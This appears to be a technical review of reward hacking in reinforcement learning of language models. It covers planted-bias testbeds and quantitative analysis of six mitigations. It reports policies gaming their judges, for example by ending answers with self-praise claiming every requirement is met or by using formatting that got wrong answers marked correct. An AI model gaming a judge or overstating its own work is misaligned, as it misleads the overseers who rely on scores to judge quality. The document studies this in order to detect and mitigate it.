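# Testing reward-hacking mitigations against biases planted in the judge

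## Training against a flawed judge, and six proposed remedies

In the reinforcement learning stage of a language model's training, the model (the *policy*) answers prompts, a *judge* scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Judges make mistakes, many of them systematic. For example, a judge may give higher marks to long or confident answers, whatever their content. Training then pushes the policy to exploit those mistakes. Researchers call this reward hacking and have proposed several remedies. One way to test a remedy is to plant a known flaw in the judge and measure how far the remedy keeps the policy from exploiting it.

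### Judges and rubrics

A program can often check answers in mathematics and coding against a known result or a set of tests. Essays and medical consultations can't be checked this way, and human raters are slow. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind's alignment team points out that a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), far too many for people to judge quickly. The team expects language models to supply a growing share of the reward used to train leading systems.

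One common kind of judge is a *reward model*: a language model with an extra output layer that turns a prompt and a response into a single number. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and training pushes the number for the preferred response above the number for the rejected one. The usual loss, as *ODIN* (2024) gives it, is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $r$ is the score, $x$ the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\sigma$ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the two scores enters. Preference data therefore never fix an absolute scale, and Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, note that adding any constant that depends on the prompt alone leaves the fit unchanged. The data also carry the raters' habits. If raters tended to pick the longer answer,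 the reward model will tend to score length as if it were quality.

The other common kind is a *prompted judge*, an ordinary language model with written grading instructions. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) includes one such set of instructions. The judge must write its own answer first, then compare two candidate answers with it, correct any errors, and consider whether the candidates are helpful, relevant and concise.

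Many prompted judges work from a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria written for each prompt. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the judge answers yes or no for each criterion. The reward is the weight of the desirable criteria that the response meets, plus the weight of the undesirable ones that it avoids, divided by the total weight, so it lies between 0 and 1. The rubrics in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) had 10 to 40 expert-written criteria for each of roughly 900 training tasks, and GPT-5-mini, a small commercial model, judged every criterion. A rubric makes the grading easier to inspect, but the language model can still get any of the yes-or-no answers wrong.

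### One training step

Much of this training uses Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. A step begins with a prompt, for which the current policy writes a group of responses (64 per question in *DeepSeekMath*). The judge scores each one. The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation:

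$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the response's score, $m$ the group's mean and $s$ its standard deviation. The result, $A_i$, is the response's *advantage*. Suppose four responses score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is about 0.22, and the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The update makes the tokens of the two better responses more likely and those of the two worse ones less likely, and a clipping rule removes the incentive to move any token's probability far at once. When the judge scores only finished responses, every token in a response gets the same advantage. If a response scored well because of its last sentence, the update makes the whole response more likely, including that sentence.

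Because of this normalization, only reward differences within the group affect training. If all the responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt, a limitation *RePO* (2025) discusses. A flaw in the judge can therefore steer training only where some responses in a group trigger it more than others do. The policy cannot learn a rewarded quirk it never produces, and training stops reinforcing the quirk once every response has it. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the rewards, so scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 would give exactly the advantages above. A later variant, Dr. GRPO, drops this division, as *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, so the size of a reward difference matters again.

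A judge can also influence a policy's output without any training. In *best-of-N selection*, the policy writes N responses and the system returns the one with the highest score. Eisenstein and colleagues use this method alongside reinforcement learning, and it takes little compute to show what a judge selects for. Best-of-N can move the output only a limited distance from the original model. This distance is usually measured by KL divergence, the average log-ratio between the probabilities that the new and original distributions assign to a response. For best-of-N, it is at most $\log N - (N-1)/N$, or about 1.8 for sixteen samples.

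### When the score and the quality part ways

Suppose a judge gives slightly higher marks to answers that end by claiming to have met every requirement. Early in training, a few responses happen to end that way and score a little better than the rest of their group, so the ending becomes more common. After a few hundred steps, the policy ends every answer by praising it, which has raised the scores without improving the answers.

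*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) splits the judge's score into true quality, a bias term and noise. It defines reward hacking as a rise in the average bias term over training while average true quality stays flat or falls. The score that the policy trains on, bias included, is the *proxy reward*, and behaviour that raises it without improving the response is a *shortcut*. The definition is strict because it excludes a policy that exploits the judge while still improving a little. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead looks for a large gap between the training judge's scores and those of a *gold judge*, a stronger judge that is never used in training and stands in for true quality.

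Hacking of this kind occurs in ordinary training runs. The DeepSeek-AI team saw the score from its helpfulness reward model rise while the policy's results on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, got worse. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model against a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and checked its verdicts with a panel of three much stronger models. At each checkpoint, they took the criteria that the weak judge had newly marked as met since the previous one and measured the share that the whole panel rejected. Over training, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts. With a stronger training judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. A better judge therefore helps a lot, but it doesn't eliminate the problem and it costs more to run.

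### Six remedies

The six remedies intervene at different points: in the training objective, the value of the reward, the reward model, or the choice of judge.

**KL penalty.** This changes the training objective. It charges the policy, at a rate β, for its KL divergence from a reference model, usually the model as it stood when training began:

$$\text{maximize}\quad \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

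where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference. The penalty targets no flaw in particular. It keeps the policy from drifting towards strange responses on which the judge's scores mean little, though Eisenstein and colleagues add that it leaves the judge's errors in place, and that some drift is desirable when it reflects real improvement. Its strength varies enormously in practice. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04, while the DeepSeek-AI team used 0.001 for a 32-billion-parameter model and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, which wipes out the charge for earlier drift.

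**Reward cap.** A cap sets an upper limit on the reward. *ODIN* describes the common form, reward clipping, which keeps every score between −c and c and is unrelated to the clipping rule in GRPO. Caps target extreme scores, on the theory that a policy earns them by exploiting the judge. They can also be conditional. For example, *AgentTune* (2026), a framework for training agents that use tools, caps the score at 0.2 when a response shares no vocabulary with the documents the agent retrieved.

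A **length penalty** also changes the value of the reward, subtracting an amount that grows with the length of the response. It addresses only the judge's preference for long answers. The simplest version, in *ODIN*, subtracts a constant times the number of tokens. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) applies a gentler penalty that starts at 4,096 tokens and rises linearly to 0.5 at the limit of 8,192. This gentler penalty stops runaway length but does not counteract a judge's preference for 800 tokens over 400.

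**Length head.** *ODIN* changes the reward model to have two outputs, or heads, whose sum predicts human preferences. An extra loss term ties one head to response length and pushes the other towards zero correlation with it. The length head is then discarded, and the policy trains on the other head alone. This method addresses the same flaw as a length penalty, but it does so within the reward model and leaves no penalty rate to tune during reinforcement learning.

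**Ensemble.** An ensemble scores each response with several judges and combines the results, for instance by taking the mean, the median, or the mean minus the standard deviation. Different judges may make different errors, so the others may not overrate a response that one judge overrates. This protects against any error specific to one judge, without anyone having to identify it beforehand. It does not protect against errors that all the judges share, and Eisenstein and colleagues found several of those.

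**Judge rotation.** Rotation also draws on several judges but uses one at a time, switching between training steps or prompts so that the policy cannot adapt to the quirks of any single judge. The closest published method is *LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024), which picks one reward model for each batch of prompts. This is meant to avoid over-optimizing a single reward model, as well as the computation and conflicting scores that come with running an ensemble. Unlike a random draw, its selection algorithm learns which reward model has been most useful and may end up choosing it most of the time. *AgentTune* draws at random, but from different wordings of the judge's prompt, and its judge is meant mainly for evaluation.

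### Why plant a bias

Training a policy under each remedy against a real, flawed judge would not reliably show which remedy works best, because nobody observes the true quality of an open-ended answer and the substitutes for it disagree. Mahmoud and colleagues treat their panel as a stronger reference and not as ground truth, with good reason. Even when the policy was trained with the stronger judge, strong judges grading by the rubric preferred it, while strong judges without the rubric preferred the model it had started from.

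Natural flaws also occur together. When Mahmoud and colleagues sorted some 53,000 wrongly credited criteria by cause, they found that in about 36% the judge had accepted part of a compound requirement, in 35% it had credited something the response never stated, and in 29% it had matched at the wrong level of detail. If a remedy reduced the total, it would be hard to tell which flaw it had acted on. Exploits of natural flaws may also not recur. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a policy that found a style of headers, bullets and bold text that led a GPT-4o judge to mark wrong answers correct. The researchers later replaced that judge with a simpler one, and the behaviour never came back in any later model or data mix, which makes it a poor basis for comparing six remedies.

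To test whether a remedy delays exploitation, we need to know when exploitation began, and the proxy reward doesn't show this. In all four of the main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the training judge's score peaked at or very near the last checkpoint, although under the weak judge the panel's score had peaked around the middle of training. Reading samples is not much help either. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* reports no systematic loss of quality when comparing responses from before and after training, but without a known flaw to look for, we can't tell how much such a reading would miss.

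A planted bias avoids these problems. Experimenters take an existing judge and add a fixed *bias bonus*, of size α, to the score of any response that shows a chosen feature, such as a closing line of self-praise. Wang and colleagues built their testbed, CHERRL, on this idea. Experimenters record both the proxy reward, which includes the bonus, and the *clean reward*, which is the judge's score before the bonus and serves as the reference for quality. Biased and unbiased runs differ only in the planted flaw, so a difference in behaviour has a known source. Experimenters can also identify the *onset* of hacking, the step at which the two rewards separate and the shortcut becomes common. The clean reward is free only of the planted bias and still contains any flaws the judge already had.

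With a planted bias in place, we can ask whether each remedy suppresses the planted exploit, how much clean reward is lost, and where the optimization pressure goes afterwards. A policy that can no longer gain from one flaw may exploit another that the remedy leaves alone. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this displacement. No published experiment appears to test all six remedies against the same planted bias, so the answers have to come from calculation, planted-bias testbeds, experiments on length, and experiments scored by a gold judge. These sources do not all deserve the same confidence.

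## How a known bias is planted in a judge

Experimenters can plant a bias by adding a bonus to an unmodified judge's score whenever a response shows a chosen feature, or by altering the preference data so that a reward model learns to score the feature higher. Adding a bonus lets them set the exact size of the bias, and Wang and colleagues used this method in their testbed, CHERRL. Altering the data is closer to how real reward models go wrong, but experimenters then control only how the feature correlates with preference in the data, and the strength of the resulting bias depends on what the reward model learns.

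### Two judges and a bonus

CHERRL runs two judges on every response. One grades the response against its rubric, as in ordinary training, and produces the clean reward. The other ignores quality and answers a single yes-or-no question: does this response show the target feature? The policy trains on the sum

$$r_{\text{proxy}} = r_{\text{clean}} + \alpha \cdot b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the second judge answers yes and 0 if it answers no. In the main runs α was 0.5, and the clean reward lies between 0 and 1, so this is a large bonus. An answer worth 0.4 that ends by praising itself earns 0.9 and beats an honest answer worth 0.8.

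Both judges are Qwen3.5-27B with different instructions, so the gap between the two rewards can't come from differences between models. Experimenters know the exact size of the bonus, but because the second judge is also a language model, what triggers the bonus is as imprecise as any other prompted judgement.

Wang and colleagues used GRPO to train a small open-weight policy model, Qwen3-4B, on two datasets. HealthBench contains synthetic medical conversations that experts wrote and reviewed, each with a rubric. VerInstruct contains English instructions with constraints that a judge can verify. The training experiments took about 2,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s, so an academic group could feasibly repeat them with remedies added.

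They planted four biases, one per run:

- **Lexical**: the bonus goes to particular words. On VerInstruct these were "empower" and its relatives, and on HealthBench a closing phrase of the "feel free to ask" kind.
- **Format**: the response must follow a fixed three-part structure, for instance with exactly three section headers.
- **Tone**: the bonus goes to blessings and to warm, reassuring sign-offs.
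- **Self-praise**: the response comments on its own merits, typically in a postscript declaring that it has met every requirement.

Lexical and format biases don't change the meaning of a response, while tone and self-praise affect what it communicates. All four are habits of style that a reader can easily spot. None of them rewards the policy for a convincing falsehood, which would be a more worrying exploit and harder to detect.

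### Fixing the onset

To identify when hacking began, Wang and colleagues track two signals at every training step. One is the reward gap, which is the proxy reward minus the clean reward, averaged over the step's responses. Since the bonus is all or nothing, the gap equals α times the share of responses that earn it. With α at 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means that one response in five earns the bonus.

The other signal is how often the shortcut appears in high-scoring responses (those with a proxy reward of at least 0.99). A pattern-matching program written for each run counts these responses, so the signal does not depend on the second judge. In the format run, for example, the program looks for three-part skeletons and ignores ordinary three-item lists, which many tasks require. The count excludes steps with 20 or fewer high-scoring responses.

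A response with the shortcut clears the 0.99 threshold with a clean reward of 0.49, while one without it needs a nearly perfect 0.99. The shortcut is therefore more common, and possibly much more common, among high-scoring responses than in the policy's output as a whole. This is partly intended, because the signal is meant to capture the behaviour that the biased judge favours.

The procedure smooths both signals over five steps and finds the first step at which both exceed their thresholds. Any single pair of thresholds would be arbitrary, so the procedure tries twelve, combining gaps of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 with prevalences of 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. The onset is the step found most often across the twelve pairs, or the earlier step if there is a tie. The spread between the earliest and latest steps found indicates how sharp the transition was.

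Two of the researchers checked these onsets by reading samples of high-scoring responses from before, around and after each one. They rated the shortcut in each sample as absent, weak or dominant, without knowing which period the sample came from. In five of the six runs where hacking occurred, the average rating rose from the first period to the last. The change was clearest in the format run, where the shortcut was visible in 30% of the samples from before the onset and 90% of those around it. In the VerInstruct self-praise run, every sample from before the onset already showed some self-praise, and in the HealthBench lexical run the rating hardly changed. The onset therefore marks when a shortcut becomes stable and well rewarded, which can be well after it first appears. A mitigation that delays the onset may still leave much of the behaviour in place.

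### Eight runs

Four biases on two datasets make eight runs. For each run, the table gives the onset with its range across the twelve threshold pairs, an odds ratio (explained in the next subsection), and the trained policy's score on a benchmark close to its training task. That benchmark is IFBench, a test of instruction following, for the VerInstruct runs and HealthBench itself for the HealthBench runs.

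| Dataset | Planted bias | Onset (range) | Odds ratio | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | lexical | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| VerInstruct | tone | no hacking | – | – |
| HealthBench | tone | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | lexical | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 | 44.4 |
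| HealthBench | self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| HealthBench | format | no hacking | – | – |

In the two runs without hacking, the proxy and clean rewards stayed close together to the end. Wang and colleagues suspect the features were too rare for the policy to find. For example, few answers to an instruction-following task end with a blessing. The researchers think much longer training might have changed the outcome.

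A run in which the policy ignores the planted bias is evidence for a remedy only if the policy exploits the same bias within the same number of steps when the remedy is absent. Short runs can also be misleading because some biases are exploited only late in training. Stopping at step 400 would have made self-praise look harmless, although it later did more damage than any other bias on either dataset.

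The damage is best measured against a control trained only on the clean reward. On IFBench, the control rose from 31.7 before training to 33.3. The policies trained with a lexical or format bias ended 6 points below the control, and the one trained with self-praise ended 9.6 points below. On HealthBench, the control rose from 42.8 to 47.4, and the biased policies ended below it by 3.0 points for lexical bias, 4.2 for tone and 11.3 for self-praise.

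Without the control, two of those HealthBench runs would have looked like successes, because the policies trained with lexical and tone biases still scored slightly higher than the model they started from. They learned some medicine along with the shortcut, but less than they would have learned from the clean reward.

After training on VerInstruct, the policy with the self-praise bias scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, a general chat benchmark graded by a language model, while the clean control scored 8.5. Yet the self-praising policy was the worst of all on IFBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that self-praise misleads the Arena-Hard grader. The two-point difference between single runs could also be noise, but the risk is real, because a grader biased toward self-praise would reward the exploit that a remedy is supposed to remove.

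### Which biases the policy finds first

The onsets range from step 68 to step 478, and Wang and colleagues explain the spread by how well each shortcut goes together with good work early in training. They took the responses from the first 60 steps, before hacking had begun in any run, and counted a response as successful if its clean reward was above 0.5. Then they computed an odds ratio, which is the odds of seeing the shortcut in a successful response divided by the odds of seeing it in an unsuccessful one:

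$$\text{OR} = \frac{p\,(1-q)}{q\,(1-p)}$$

where $p$ is the share of successful responses that show the shortcut and $q$ is the share of unsuccessful ones that do. A ratio of 1 means that the shortcut is equally common in good and bad answers. For self-praise on VerInstruct the ratio was 0.53, so the odds of finding it in a good answer were about half the odds of finding it in a bad one.

A plausible explanation is that when a feature tends to come with good answers, training on quality already makes it more common, and the bonus speeds this up. When the feature tends to come with bad answers, the bonus has to outweigh the lower clean reward before the feature can spread. In the table, the two self-praise runs have the lowest ratios and by far the latest onsets, while the three runs with ratios above 0.9 all have onsets before step 120.

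However, six runs are very few for a correlation. The rank correlation between odds ratio and onset is −0.83, and chance alone would produce one at least that strong, in either direction, about 6% of the time. Much of the correlation comes from self-praise, which accounts for two of the six runs. The calculation excludes the two runs that never hacked.

The ratio also depends on when it is measured. When Wang and colleagues recomputed it for two of the runs over the first 30 steps instead of 60, it rose from 0.86 to 1.01 for format on VerInstruct and fell from 0.91 to 0.78 for lexical bias on HealthBench. Over the shorter window, the format shortcut looks much better aligned with good work than the lexical one, yet the policy took 210 steps longer to exploit the format shortcut. Agreement with quality probably helps a policy find a shortcut, but these data can't separate its effect from other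 influences, especially how often the policy initially produces the feature. Other researchers have used that frequency to predict which flaw a policy exploits first.

### How fast exploitation grows, and the size of the bonus

Hacking usually spread quickly once it began. In five of the six runs, the shortcut's incidence rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The exception was the format run on VerInstruct, where candidate onsets spanned 142 steps, which also suggests a slow transition.

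Wang and colleagues thought the format might be hard for a small model to write. To test this, they explicitly asked Qwen3-4B to produce each feature and had the second judge decide whether it succeeded. Over 300 trials, the success rate was 100% for lexical bias, about 99% for tone, 95% for self-praise and only 66% for format. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on one slow run, and the same dataset's instructions may also have made a rigid three-part layout awkward.

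They also varied the size of the bonus, α, in two of the runs. For lexical bias on HealthBench, the shortcut reached 20% of responses at step 139 with α at 0.3, at step 93 with 0.5, and at step 80 with 1.0. Raising α from 0.3 to 0.5 made this happen 46 steps earlier, but doubling it to 1.0 made it happen only 13 steps earlier still. The normalization in GRPO is probably one reason. When the bonus already accounts for most of the spread of scores within a group, a larger bonus widens the spread, but dividing by the standard deviation cancels the widening.

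For format on VerInstruct, the size of the bonus made almost no difference to how fast the shortcut spread. A smoothed measure of its prevalence reached 20% at steps 171, 171 and 169 for the three values of α, and 30% at steps 311, 311 and 312. This fits the explanation above, because a larger bonus would not help much if the policy's difficulty in writing the format was slowing the spread.

The onset of the format run came earlier as the bonus grew, moving from step 316 at the smallest bonus to 301 and then 262 at the largest. Part of that shift may come from the measurement. The reward gap is α times the share of responses with the bonus, so a fixed gap of 0.10 requires 33% of responses to earn the bonus when α is 0.3 but only 10% when α is 1.0. If the thresholds stayed the same throughout, a larger bonus would reach them sooner even with no change in the policy's behaviour. A threshold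 set as a share of responses would be better for comparing onsets across bonus sizes, or under a remedy that rescales the reward.

### The clean reward has flaws of its own

Since the clean reward comes from an ordinary language model, Wang and colleagues checked it against human grading. They sampled 24 evaluation steps from different runs, and two of the researchers scored the responses using the same rubrics and guidelines as the judge. On average, the human and automated scores differed by 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

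That average error is reasonably small, and much smaller than the 0.5 bonus. But it doesn't show whether the judge's mistakes are random or lean in one direction, and a policy can exploit only those that lean in one direction. The graders also followed the rubric, so the check would not catch flaws in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues treat such flaws as a separate failure from a judge's mistakes.

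The clean judge may already share the planted bias. If it gives self-praising answers an extra 0.05, the policy receives 0.55 for self-praise while the experimenters record a bonus of 0.5, and the clean reward overstates the quality of every self-praising response. The best available safeguard is to train a control policy on the clean reward alone, because the planted bonus can't be the cause of any shortcut that also becomes common in the control.

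### Finding the onset from the logs alone

A company training a model against a real judge has no clean reward to compare with the judge's scores. Wang and colleagues therefore tested whether an automated auditor could find the planted onsets from ordinary training logs. Their Reward Hacking Detection Agent is a language model with tools for reading samples and running calculations. It receives each response with its training step, prompt, rubric and proxy score, but nothing about the clean reward or the planted bias.

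The better of its two versions, built on the Qwen3.5-plus model, missed the six onsets by 20 steps on average. Most of that error came from the format run, where it put the onset at step 383 instead of 301. Step 383 is still within the range that the twelve threshold pairs produced. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, worked from the same logs and missed by an average of 33 to 70 steps, depending on the underlying model. A simpler monitor, which read the policy's reasoning and answers at 16 fixed steps but not the scores, raised no alarm in any of the three HealthBench runs.

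Finding when a shortcut emerged depended on looking at the middle of training. The successful searches started with a broad sweep, settled on a suspected shortcut, and then narrowed down the steps over which it became common. In one failed search, the agent compared little more than the first and last checkpoints of the VerInstruct lexical run. It recognized the correct shortcut, but only after the shortcut was widespread, and it put the onset at step 631, more than 500 steps late.

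The agent detects hacking but does not stop it. CHERRL reports no tests of mitigations. Wang and colleagues say their training objective includes a KL penalty, but they don't compare different strengths of it, and they leave fixes to future work. For a test of the six remedies, they provide the experimental setup and a set of untreated runs to compare against.

### Planting an artifact in preference data

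The other way to plant a bias is to alter the preference data before training the reward model. Experimenters insert a phrase into some of the responses, more often into the preferred ones, and then train the model as usual. The model should learn to treat the phrase as a sign of quality, much as real reward models learn to treat length as one.

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) planted a bias by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of each preferred response with probability 0.1, in a dataset of about 700,000 pairs. Apart from the occasional response that already opened this way, only preferred responses contain the phrase, so nothing in the data keeps the reward model from giving it ever more weight.

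They trained an ordinary reward model and the robust reward model of the title on the doctored data. The robust model's training data also included responses borrowed from other prompts. A response that answered the prompt counted as the winner over one that answered a different prompt, and two irrelevant responses counted as a tie. A borrowed response may well open with the planted phrase and still lose, which weakens the link between the phrase and winning. The method doesn't require anyone to know what the artifact is.

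Liu and colleagues measured the effect with best-of-N selection rather than by training a policy with reinforcement learning. They sampled 8 or 64 responses per prompt from Gemma-2-9b-it, an open model from Google, added the phrase to each response with a probability of 5%, 10%, 20% or 50%, and recorded how often the winning response contained it. Winning responses contained the phrase more often under the ordinary reward model than under the robust one.

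The same bias can look mild or overwhelming depending on N, the number of samples. At an injection rate of 5%, a reward model unaffected by the phrase would pick a response containing it 5% of the time. One that always prefers the phrase would pick such a response whenever at least one sample contains it, which happens 34% of the time with 8 samples and 96% with 64. Because the experimenters add the phrase by hand, the test skips a stage that mattered a lot in CHERRL, where the policy had to find the shortcut by itself.

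In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) went on to train a policy. In their prompts, the user asked a question and suggested an answer while admitting to being unsure. The phrase "Yes, you are right." opened the preferred response in 80% of cases and the rejected one in the other 20%. A reward model that learned nothing else from such pairs would give the phrase a bonus of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, since that is the score difference at which it predicts an 80% chance of winning. A real reward model also learns from the content of the answers, so the actual bonus could be quite different. Planting a bias through data therefore means losing some control over its size.

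The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model against each of three reward models, then sampled 50 responses to each test prompt and measured the percentage of prompts for which all 50 contained the phrase. With the ordinary reward model, the figure was 92.67%. The other two reward models had an extra loss term that penalizes any difference between the scores of responses with and without the phrase. Applying the term to all responses together reduced the figure to 62.64%, and applying it separately to preferred and rejected responses reduced it to 19.78%. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

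A prompt counts only if all 50 of its responses contain the phrase, so the phrase may have appeared in more than 19.78% of the responses. The policy had already gone through supervised training on the preferred responses, most of which began with the phrase, and Wang, Zhao and colleagues note that it tended to use the phrase by default. The reward models can still be compared because all three policies had the same starting point, but the 92.67% doesn't measure how much reinforcement learning added. The answer that the user suggests in these prompts is correct, so "Yes, you are right" is true. The experiment therefore measures how well a verbal habit takes hold, not whether the policy learns to flatter a user who is wrong.

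The same researchers planted another kind of correlation by removing examples from sets of film, restaurant and shoe reviews until every positive review was linked to a particular concept, such as food. The policy labelled reviews as positive or negative, so they could check its accuracy against known answers without a judge. On restaurant reviews with price as the concept, the stricter version of the extra loss term reduced a measure of the planted bias from 18.88 to 0.52, and accuracy on reviews that mention price rose from 71% to 99%. On film reviews with acting as the concept, the bias shrank from −20.94 to −7.68, but accuracy on reviews that don't mention acting fell from 76% to 55%, which is poor for a choice between two labels. Suppressing a planted bias can evidently damage the useful part of the reward, and measuring only the bias would have made both cases look successful.

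Researchers can also plant a bias without training a model on it. The benchmark in *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) rewrites wrong answers to be longer, more structured or more upbeat, then checks whether a judge still prefers the right ones.

The choice between these methods depends partly on the mitigation being tested. A KL penalty or a reward cap acts on whatever score the policy receives, so experimenters can test it by adding a bonus to the score, as CHERRL does. A length head operates during reward-model training and can't affect a bonus added to the finished score, so testing it requires planting the bias in the preference data. Experimenters then have no clean reward by default. The nearest substitute is a second reward model trained on the unaltered data, but two separately trained models will also disagree for reasons unrelated to the planted phrase.

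## What each remedy should do to a planted bonus, worked out in numbers

We can calculate what each of the six remedies should do to a planted bonus. The example uses CHERRL's main setting, with a clean reward between 0 and 1 and a bonus of 0.5. The planted feature is a closing line of self-praise, 20 tokens long, which the untrained policy writes in 1% of its responses. All the percentages below for this example are calculated, not measured in training runs.

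The calculation assumes that training continues until the objective reaches its maximum, that the policy can shift probability freely from any response to any other, and that self-praise is equally common in good and bad answers. It also assumes that the training algorithm leaves rewards on their original scale, as Dr. GRPO does. GRPO rescales them within each group, which changes several of the answers, so it is treated separately below. The results describe only where training ends up, not how fast it gets there, and a real run may stop well before that point.

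### The KL penalty

The objective with a KL penalty has a known optimum, which Lamparth and colleagues use throughout their analysis:

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Each response starts with its probability under the reference model and gains a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Now compare two equally good responses, one of which ends in self-praise. Their rewards differ by α, so training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by $e^{\alpha/\beta}$. If self-praise is independent of quality, the same factor applies to its odds across all responses:

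$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\; e^{\alpha/\beta}$$

where $p_0$ is the starting rate and $p$ the final one. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.1, the factor is $e^5$, or about 148. Odds of 1 to 99 become roughly 1.5 to 1, and 60% of responses end in self-praise. The result depends heavily on β and on the starting rate:

| Starting rate | β = 0.04 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
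| 0.1% | 99.6% | 13% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| 1% | over 99.9% | 60% | 7% | 2.7% |
| 10% | over 99.9% | 94% | 45% | 23% |

A penalty of 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, would do almost nothing against a bonus of this size. A penalty of 0.5 would keep a rare shortcut close to its starting rate, but a habit already present in one response out of ten would still become more than twice as common.

The formula depends only on the ratio of α to β. Lamparth and colleagues note that, in general, multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by it, so a value of β means little unless the scale of the rewards is known. The planted phrase "Yes, you are right." was worth about 1.39 in theory, on a reward model's scale, and holding it to the 7% in the table would require a β of about 0.69 instead of 0.25. A remedy that happens to shrink all the rewards also strengthens the KL penalty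 relative to them, and an experimenter could easily credit the remedy itself with the effect of the stronger penalty.

The penalty limits genuine improvement in the same way. Suppose the policy also has a better method of answering, which it uses 1% of the time and which raises the clean reward by 0.5. That method spreads to the same 60% of responses with β at 0.1, 7% at 0.25 and 2.7% at 0.5. The penalty holds back a skill less when the starting model already uses it often. If half of the model's answers have a clean reward of 0.4 and the other half 0.8, the average starts at 0.60 and rises to 0.79 with β at 0.1, 0.73 at 0.25 and 0.68 at 0.5. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 therefore cuts self-praise from 60% to 2.7% but gives up about three fifths of the gain in clean reward. That may be a good trade-off when the shortcut is rare and the skill is common, but it is a bad one if training is supposed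 to bring out rare skills.

Real shortcuts are seldom independent of quality. In CHERRL, self-praise was more common in bad answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that a behaviour becomes more common exactly when the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is larger over responses with the behaviour than over responses without it. The behaviour's odds are multiplied by the ratio of the first average to the second. If self-praising answers are all worse by 0.1, the effective bonus is 0.4, and the final rate at β = 0.1 is 36% instead of 60%.

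Because the average is of an exponential, the best responses dominate it when β is small. Suppose that, with no bonus planted, one style of answer gets a reward of 0.9 one time in five and 0.3 otherwise, for a mean of 0.42, while every other answer gets 0.5. With β at 0.1, the style's odds still grow elevenfold, because training can concentrate on the fifth that scores well, whereas with β at 0.5 they fall slightly. An average taken before training, such as the clean reward with and without a feature, can therefore wrongly predict whether a weakly restrained policy will use the feature more or less.

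### A cap at 1

A perfect answer has a clean reward of 1, so the obvious cap on the total reward is also 1. A response with a clean reward of 0.5 and a line of self-praise already reaches this cap, so the policy has no reason to improve the rest of the answer. Without the cap, it would be rewarded for both the self-praise and the improvement. For better answers, the cap removes most of the bonus, so self-praise adds only 0.1 to an answer with a clean reward of 0.9.

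How much the cap helps depends on how well the policy does the task. For the policy whose answers are worth 0.4 or 0.8, with β at 0.1, the cap reduces self-praise from 60% to about 9%, because training favours the 0.8 answers anyway and the cap cuts their bonus to 0.2. On a harder task, where the same policy's answers are worth 0.1 or 0.5, the cap removes none of the bonus and self-praise still reaches 60%. Every policy that Wang and colleagues trained on HealthBench scored below 50 out of 100, so a typical answer there would probably receive the full bonus.

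A lower cap suppresses self-praise more. In the easier example, a cap at 0.8 reduces it to about 2%. However, that cap also removes any reward for improving an answer beyond 0.8, and the experimenter has to know in advance roughly how good an honest answer can be.

### Length penalties and length heads

To cancel a bonus of 0.5 for 20 tokens of self-praise, a length penalty must subtract 0.025 per token. An honest answer of 300 tokens then loses 7.5 on a scale where the best possible answer scores 1. Deleting any 40 tokens raises the reward as much as turning a worthless answer into a perfect one, so the policy would get the highest reward by writing almost nothing.

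A length penalty small enough to be tolerable has little effect on the shortcut. A penalty of 0.1 per 100 tokens lowers the reward for the 300-token answer by 0.3 and reduces the bonus for self-praise from 0.5 to 0.48. With β at 0.1, the final rate of self-praise falls from 60% to 55%. Even an extreme penalty has no effect on a planted preference for "empower" over "help" if the two versions have the same number of tokens.

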